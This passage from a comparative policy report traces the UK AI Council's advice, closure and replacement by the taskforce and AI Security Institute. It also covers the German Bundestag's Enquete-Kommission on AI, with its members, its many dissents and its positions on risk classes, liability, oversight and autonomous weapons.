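| Larger, lasting public investment | A research programme to align existing funding schemes | New programme, no stated increase in its summary |
| Many more postgraduate places | Continued support for existing PhD, master's and conversion courses | Already under way |
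| An independent body to recommend next steps on governance | A white paper on regulation, written by the government | New, but not independent |
| Public scrutiny of automated decisions, perhaps through a Public Interest Data Bill | Work towards a transparency standard for public bodies | Promised in 2020; no bill |
| AI for defence | A defence AI centre | Announced before the Roadmap |

The bill, which was Tisné's subject, would have required transparency about automated decisions, given the public a right to meaningful input and allowed the authorities to impose sanctions. The strategy's list of actions does not include the bill, the online academy or the tax relief. The white paper, due in early 2022, appeared in March 2023.

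The strategy was a success for the council, but it is hard to tell how much of its content came from the council's advice. Members and officials had been talking every quarter for two years, so the Roadmap may in places have asked for what officials already intended to do. The influence of a commission that reports once and closes is easier to trace, because policy before its report can be compared with policy after it.

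### Risk before and after ChatGPT

In the Roadmap, the council treated risk mainly as a threat to public trust. It noted that automating public services especially endangers the rights of the poorest, and it wanted independent ethics committees to consider such projects. It also proposed a major research programme on safe and explainable AI. It did not mention AGI, human extinction or loss of control, though the outside contributors it thanked included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had warned about loss of control for years.

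Ministers went further than their advisers in the strategy, writing that they took seriously the long-term risk of “non-aligned” AGI, meaning AGI whose aims do not match those of people, and promising work on preventing catastrophic risks. The council had discussed the strategy two weeks before publication, but the minutes contain nothing about this passage.

The AI Council's 2022 meetings focused on regulation. In April, members advised the government to create “a risk appetite that will encourage innovation” (AI Council, 2022). In September, they wanted more clarity on how regulators would measure risk, and saw a diverse workforce as a way to combat bias (AI Council, 2022).

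ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. Within weeks the AI Council had drafted a memo on the type of AI behind it, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022). The council's main fear was that Britain would come to depend on foreign companies. It argued that unless Britain built its own capability, it would be “handing the keys” of a strategic technology to them. Adrian Joseph of BT, who had joined the council after 2019, also urged MPs to support national investment in large language models, the New Statesman reported.

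The following April, the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023) added testing to the council's advice. Five members, led by Lawrence, prepared the paper. Foundation models are large models, including language models, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The members wanted the country to be able to perform seven functions. They put “scrutinise” at the top, which meant rigorously testing what these models can and cannot do before deployment. The harms they listed were bias, false information, loss of privacy, monopoly, job losses and damage to vulnerable communities. They also wanted places to test models for national security purposes.

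The full AI Council met on 26 April 2023, mostly to discuss the regulation white paper (AI Council, 2023). Officials also described the new Foundation Model Taskforce and its initial £100 million in funding, and members offered their support. By the last meeting, on 21 June, AI safety research had its own agenda item. According to the minutes (AI Council, 2023), members raised the risks AI posed to democratic processes and the risks from the government's own use of it. They thought Britain should try to influence AI systems before their release. Some of their other suggestions, such as raising public understanding and “broadening intellectual property rights”, had little to do with making advanced systems safe.

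Warner was much blunter in public. According to the BBC's *Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns*, he had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and wanted strong limits on the computing power used for AGI. He thought governments might eventually ban algorithms above a certain size. He argued that nobody could give a good scientific reason why machines as clever as people should be safe. His company, Faculty, helped customers use OpenAI's products, so he was calling for limits on a business partner's work.

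Warner attended the June meeting, but the minutes do not record who said what, so we cannot tell whether he made the same case there. Hall disagreed with him. That October, a member of the House of Lords asked her whether AI might kill everyone. She answered that it would not in our lifetimes, and that regulating facial recognition mattered more to her. The council never published a view on their disagreement.

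### Why the council closed

The government announced the AI Council's closure on 7 July 2023. According to the UK government's *AI Council* (2023), the reason was that members' terms were ending. A wider group of experts would now advise the department for science and technology on AI and other subjects.

Expiring terms are a weak explanation for the council's closure. Members who had joined in 2019 had already served more than three years, the terms of reference allowed a second term, and ministers could have appointed new people. The end of members' terms gave ministers a convenient moment to close the council but did not oblige them to. In the strategy, ministers had promised to “renew and strengthen” the council and had expected it to hold them to account for carrying out their plans, but they closed it 21 months later.

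A more convincing reason is that the government wanted a different kind of advice. At the council's last meeting, officials said they wanted to consult experts individually as issues arose. Scully (2023), speaking as a minister in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, similarly told Parliament that the new group would broaden the range of views. Ministers invited all the council's members to join it. But experts consulted one at a time do not have to agree on a common position, and departments' duty to answer the council's recommendations ended when it closed.

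Hall described the result to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 17 October 2023 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She said she no longer received official updates and learned what the government was doing from the press and her other advisory roles. She believed she was still the national AI skills champion, but nobody had confirmed it. She could not say whether a working AI strategy existed. She added that the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had also been disbanded that August.

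Hall acknowledged that she had an interest in defending a body she had proposed and sat on. She told the committee that public funding for AI research and PhD training was continuing, but complained that the government had narrowed its attention to the safety of the most powerful models while skills and education slipped. She wanted a new council to “hold the Government's feet to the fire” across the whole strategy, and did not want the taskforce to take on skills and education.

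### From the taskforce to the AI Security Institute

According to Hall, the taskforce first considered whether Britain should develop its own large language models. It turned to safety after the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, chose Ian Hogarth to chair it in June 2023. Hogarth, a technology investor, had publicly called for a slower race towards very powerful AI. That July, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in a personal essay that the taskforce should evaluate the most advanced models and look for unknown and dangerous capabilities (Clark, 2023, *What should the UK’s £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*).

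The Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on crime and national security. Ministers said it would not focus on bias, which had been a regular concern of the AI Council.

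Council members read policy papers and advised ministers, whereas the institute's staff test models directly. They obtain access to a model, sometimes before its release, and set it tasks such as breaking into a simulated network. They may switch off the model's safeguards to find out what it can do without them, as they did in their cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra. Only testing can establish whether a model can attack a network, but it cannot settle whether schools should teach AI or which regulator needs more money. Testing also depends on access. Leading developers agreed to voluntary testing at Bletchley, but no law required them to give the institute access. France, whose commission had opposed a single safety office, later gave similar work to INESIA.

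### Who advises ministers now

No single body has replaced the council. In January 2025 the investor Matt Clifford produced the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which made 50 recommendations to the government, and became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. He left that summer. Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, took over the role later that year, which brought testing and policy advice closer together.

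The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the Prime Minister on all of science, has a subgroup on AI. Other panels have narrower remits. The Government Digital Service lists Lawrence as a member of its responsible AI panel. The UK government's *AI Energy Council terms of reference* set up another unpaid group, on a single topic, for a first term of 12 months. Ministers have plenty of advice on AI, but Hall's proposal for one independent council to follow the whole strategy has not been carried out.

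The main request in the council's December 2022 memo is also still open. In March 2026 a Labour member told Parliament that Britain had no large language model of its own, according to Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026). In a debate that June, published in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, another speaker argued that the Alan Turing Institute could lead the training of one for millions of pounds, and said the Council for Science and Technology's AI subgroup was convinced of this. In July, after the United States had restricted access to the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a House of Commons committee warned that Britain “may not be able to count on its allies” for such technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

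## The German Bundestag's Enquete-Kommission on AI, 2018 to 2020

Half the members of Germany's commission were serving members of parliament, while the other three bodies had none. The Bundestag can set up an Enquete-Kommission under rule 56 of its rules of procedure to prepare decisions on large and important subjects. It must do so if a quarter of its members ask, so the opposition can force an inquiry the governing parties do not want. The party groups try to agree on the commission's members, and if they fail, each group names a share in proportion to its size. The commission must report early enough for the Bundestag to debate the result before the next election. The rule does not require a vote on the recommendations or a reply from the government.

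### Mandate and members

The Bundestag created this commission on 28 June 2018 under the title “Artificial Intelligence – Social Responsibility and Economic, Social and Ecological Potential”. Its members were to study how AI affects society, the economy and the environment, and recommend action to lawmakers, according to the English summary of the final report (Bundestag, 2020). The mandate thus gave social responsibility the same rank as economic potential, while France's commission had to work out how the country could lead.

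The commission had 19 members of parliament and 19 experts. Daniela Kolbe, a Social Democrat, chaired it and was present when the Bundestag's president received the report, according to a caption in the Bundestag's *Übergabe von Berichten* (2020). The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD) governed together at the time. The opposition consisted of the far-right AfD, the liberal FDP, the Left and the Greens.

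| Expert | Named by | Post during the commission |
|---|---|---|
| Susanne Dehmel | CDU/CSU | Executive, Bitkom (digital industry association) |
| Wolfgang Ecker | CDU/CSU | Engineer, Infineon |
| Alexander Filipović | CDU/CSU | Professor of media ethics |
| Tina Klüwer | CDU/CSU | Founder, parlamind |
| Antonio Krüger | CDU/CSU | Chief executive, German Research Center for AI |
| Jörg Müller-Lietzkow | CDU/CSU | Professor of media economics |
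| Sebastian Wieczorek | CDU/CSU | Machine learning manager, SAP |
| Sami Haddadin | SPD | Professor of robotics |
| Jan Kuhlen | SPD | Lawyer |
| Lena-Sophie Müller | SPD | Managing director, Initiative D21 |
| Lothar Schröder | SPD | Board member, ver.di (trade union), until 2019 |
| Boris Hollas | AfD | Professor of computer science |
| Knut Löschke | AfD | Entrepreneur |
| Aljoscha Burchardt | FDP | Researcher, German Research Center for AI |
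| Andrea Martin | FDP | Manager, IBM |
| Florian Butollo | Left | Sociologist of work |
| Katharina Zweig | Left | Professor of computer science |
| Hannah Bast | Greens | Professor of computer science |
| Stefan Heumann | Greens | Director, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (think tank) |

About half the experts came from universities and research institutes. None held a post in AI safety, though Zweig studied how automated decisions go wrong.

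The commission split into six project groups, one each on the economy, the state, health, mobility and the media, and one on work, education and research. Each party group chaired one, and the AfD chaired the one on the media, according to the Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020). Schröder and Röspel (2020), both members of the commission, count 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups. Many of the 2020 meetings took place by video because of the pandemic.

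### Seventy-one dissenting opinions

The French commission reported a majority consensus and printed no dissent. The German report of 28 October 2020 runs to about 800 pages and, by Schröder and Röspel's count, contains 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to them.

The disagreements began early. In the economy group's interim summary, which the Bundestag published in December 2019, the majority listed obstacles to collecting personal data among Germany's weaknesses. The SPD and the Greens rejected that assessment in a footnote. A minority argued that the state should fund only AI that serves the common good. The members also disagreed about whether an AI system is a neutral “empty shell” that takes on the values of whoever uses it.

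The CDU/CSU was the largest group but had no majority, and it dissented even from parts of the report's summary, including the chapter on people and society. That chapter proposes a digital tax on the AI-based services of platforms and social networks to protect media diversity. According to the Bundestag, eight CDU/CSU politicians and four of the group's experts signed the dissent. The three experts whom the CDU/CSU had sent to the media project group, Filipović, Klüwer and Müller-Lietzkow, did not sign, so experts did not always follow the party that had nominated them.

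The commission was divided over whether teaching software should process pupils' personal data. Such software can adapt exercises to each pupil if it records what that pupil gets wrong, and the majority was willing to allow this. The Left objected in a dissenting opinion, because it wanted AI to analyse teaching materials and methods instead of individual learners. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021) records that the parties restated their positions at a meeting of the research committee on 18 November 2020. The SPD said there that research projects had shown benefits for learning, but that it firmly rejected using AI to monitor behaviour or grade pupils.

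The SPD and the Left both wanted to prevent surveillance in schools. The SPD would let the software have the data but forbid certain uses, while the Left would withhold the data entirely. The SPD's approach keeps the benefits of personalised teaching but depends on schools and suppliers obeying the limits for as long as the records exist. The Left's approach is safer but gives up most of what makes such software useful. This disagreement is more informative to a member of parliament voting on a school data law than a compromise sentence both sides could sign.

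The right to dissent also has a drawback, because the commission prints whatever a group submits. In the same committee meeting, the SPD called it intolerable that the AfD had claimed in a dissent that asylum seekers with degrees had lower IQs than German secondary school pupils.

### Risk classes, liability and discrimination

Members disagreed about whether the law should sort AI systems into risk classes in advance. The Data Ethics Commission, a separate expert group that advised the government, had proposed five levels in 2019, from systems that need no special rules to systems that the state should ban. According to Schröder and Röspel's extracts from its report, the Enquete-Kommission recommended a looser approach. It did not want to place AI under general suspicion, and it would limit requirements to high-risk applications. How transparent a system had to be would depend on how critical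 it was in each case. Authorities that already supervised a sector would do most of the checking.

This mostly postponed the dispute, since somebody still has to decide which applications are high-risk. The project group on the state had been more definite, wanting public bodies to check the risk class of the AI they use and meet the corresponding transparency requirements.

The commission thought existing liability law could compensate people harmed by AI systems, and it saw no urgent need for new rules. But it asked for technical standards that make a system's workings traceable, so that an injured person can prove what happened. Until such standards exist, someone with a valid legal claim may be unable to prove it.

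To guard against discrimination, the commission proposed that public bodies using AI in decisions on matters such as social benefits should regularly check both the machine's result and the official's final decision. A check on the software alone would miss an official who corrects its mistakes for some applicants but not for others.

### When an official follows the machine

The commission based its legal analysis of human oversight on the German constitutional principle that courts must be able to review what the state does to people. When the law gives an official discretion, judges need to know the reasons for the decision, and neural networks could not supply them. The commission concluded that such systems were unsuitable for discretionary decisions as long as they remained black boxes. A public body could fully automate a decision only if a law expressly allowed it and prescribed a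 fixed result once certain conditions were met.

Software that only advises an official was harder to judge, because no law covered it. The commission reasoned that if officials nearly always follow the advice, the advice itself burdens the citizen, and using it may require a legal basis. Nobody knew how often officials contradicted the software, so the commission asked for studies. Making the legal answer depend on what officials actually do is more useful than a general demand to keep a human in charge, because an official who approves every recommendation provides little oversight.

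The commission also wanted people to keep making decisions about staff, and it opposed letting filters automatically delete online content whose legality depends on context.

### Strong AI and autonomous weapons

The commission dealt briefly with "strong" AI, meaning machines with the full range of human abilities. It wrote that no existing system came anywhere near those abilities, that scientists disagreed about how close AI could ever come, and that strong AI was very unlikely in the short or medium term. It therefore concentrated on "weak" AI that was already in use or seemed realistic within the next few years.

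That was a defensible choice for a body that had two years to cover six policy fields, but it left parliament with little advice on what to do if the forecast was wrong. The forecast has not held up well. ChatGPT appeared two years after the report, and by late 2026 AI models had taken over a simulated company network unaided in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, though nobody was actively defending it. The first part of the commission's statement was fair in 2020 but is no longer true.

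The commission asked the federal government to continue its existing policy of working for a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The NSCAI rejected such a ban a few months later. The commission wanted an approach that as many states as possible could join, but its summary does not explain how anyone would verify a ban. In April 2026 a United Nations expert group was still negotiating over a definition and the need for strict bans, as AfD members noted in a question printed in the Bundesregierung's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026).

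### A strategy that did not wait

The government wrote its AI strategy while the commission was getting started, and updated it five weeks after the final report.

| Date | Commission | Federal government |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | The Bundestag creates it | |
| September 2018 | First meeting | |
| November 2018 | | Adopts its AI strategy, with €3 billion up to 2025 |
| December 2019 | Three project groups publish interim results | |
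| April 2020 | | Declines to comment on them |
| June 2020 | | Adds €2 billion for AI in a pandemic recovery package |
| 28 October 2020 | Final report | |
| 2 December 2020 | | Adopts the updated strategy |

The government had not planned to wait for the commission's report, and its update came out later only because it was delayed. Green members had asked what ministers would do with the interim recommendations. They worried that the government would not take up this commission's report, as they believed had happened with one by an earlier Enquete-Kommission on the internet. The federal government replied in *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) that it did not act on provisional reports. It intended to finish the update in the first half of 2020, although the commission was not due to report until after the summer.

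Three weeks after the report came out, the government told the research committee that its strategy should be continued rather than revised. The update put new emphasis on sustainability, the pandemic and European cooperation, all of which the commission had also stressed. The economy group had called for much more public funding in 2019, noting that one Chinese city planned to spend €12.8 billion on AI. That argument may have contributed to the extra funding, but the government announced the funding four months before the final report, as part of a much larger package. The government also told the committee that it planned no funds for moving research into business.

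The Bundestag made modest use of the report. It debated the interim results in December 2019, and its research committee drew on the final report in November 2020 while considering an AfD motion for a central AI campus. Every other party voted against the motion, and it failed.

### Praise, complaints and later law

The industry association Bitkom (2020) called the report mammoth and a lasting work of reference. Bitkom had ties to the commission, since Dehmel had been a member. In *Nicht besonders clever*, which discusses AI in journalism, Hoffmann (2020) found that the commission had no convincing answers to the questions it raised.

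Members were divided too. In the research committee, the CDU/CSU praised the balance between responsibility and opportunity. The FDP complained that the word “risk” appeared twice as often as “opportunity”, and that two years of work had produced a PDF that machines could not read. The Greens considered the recommendations a good basis, but regretted that research had no project group and that the public had played too small a part. Schröder compared the report with 21 demands of his trade union and found that it met 15 fully and four partly, but did not meet those for state-funded part-time training and whistleblower protection.

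*Künstliche Intelligenz parlamentarisch (mit)gestalten*, a 2021 study by Vater and Geitz of forty years of Enquete reports on information technology, found that recent reports give parliament fewer concrete recommendations than earlier ones. Some of the AI commission's proposals fit that pattern. For example, it recommended examining whether and to what extent it would make sense to criminalize deliberately de-anonymizing data.

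Some of the commission's more specific proposals did become law. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess an employer's use of AI can call in an outside expert without proving that it needs one. This fits the commission's call to modernise employees' say over technology, though the 2018 strategy had already promised to protect it. The commission also wanted the law to require social networks to give researchers access to data. Germany introduced a limited version of this requirement in 2021, and the European Union followed with a broader one in its Digital Services Act of 2022.

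The EU settled the argument over risk classes with its AI Act of 2024, which bans some uses and puts the heaviest duties on high-risk ones. The act combines the advance classification that had divided the commission with the limit it had recommended. During the final negotiations in 2023, Germany joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The commission's advice was little help here, because a model with thousands of possible uses has no single application whose risk an authority can judge. On liability, the EU went further than the commission had thought necessary, with a 2024 directive that extends product liability to software and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

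In June 2026 a Bundestag committee was still reporting on the German law to carry out the AI Act (*Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026). The government's plan gives the central role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, but leaves many products with the authorities that already check them, much as the commission had wanted.
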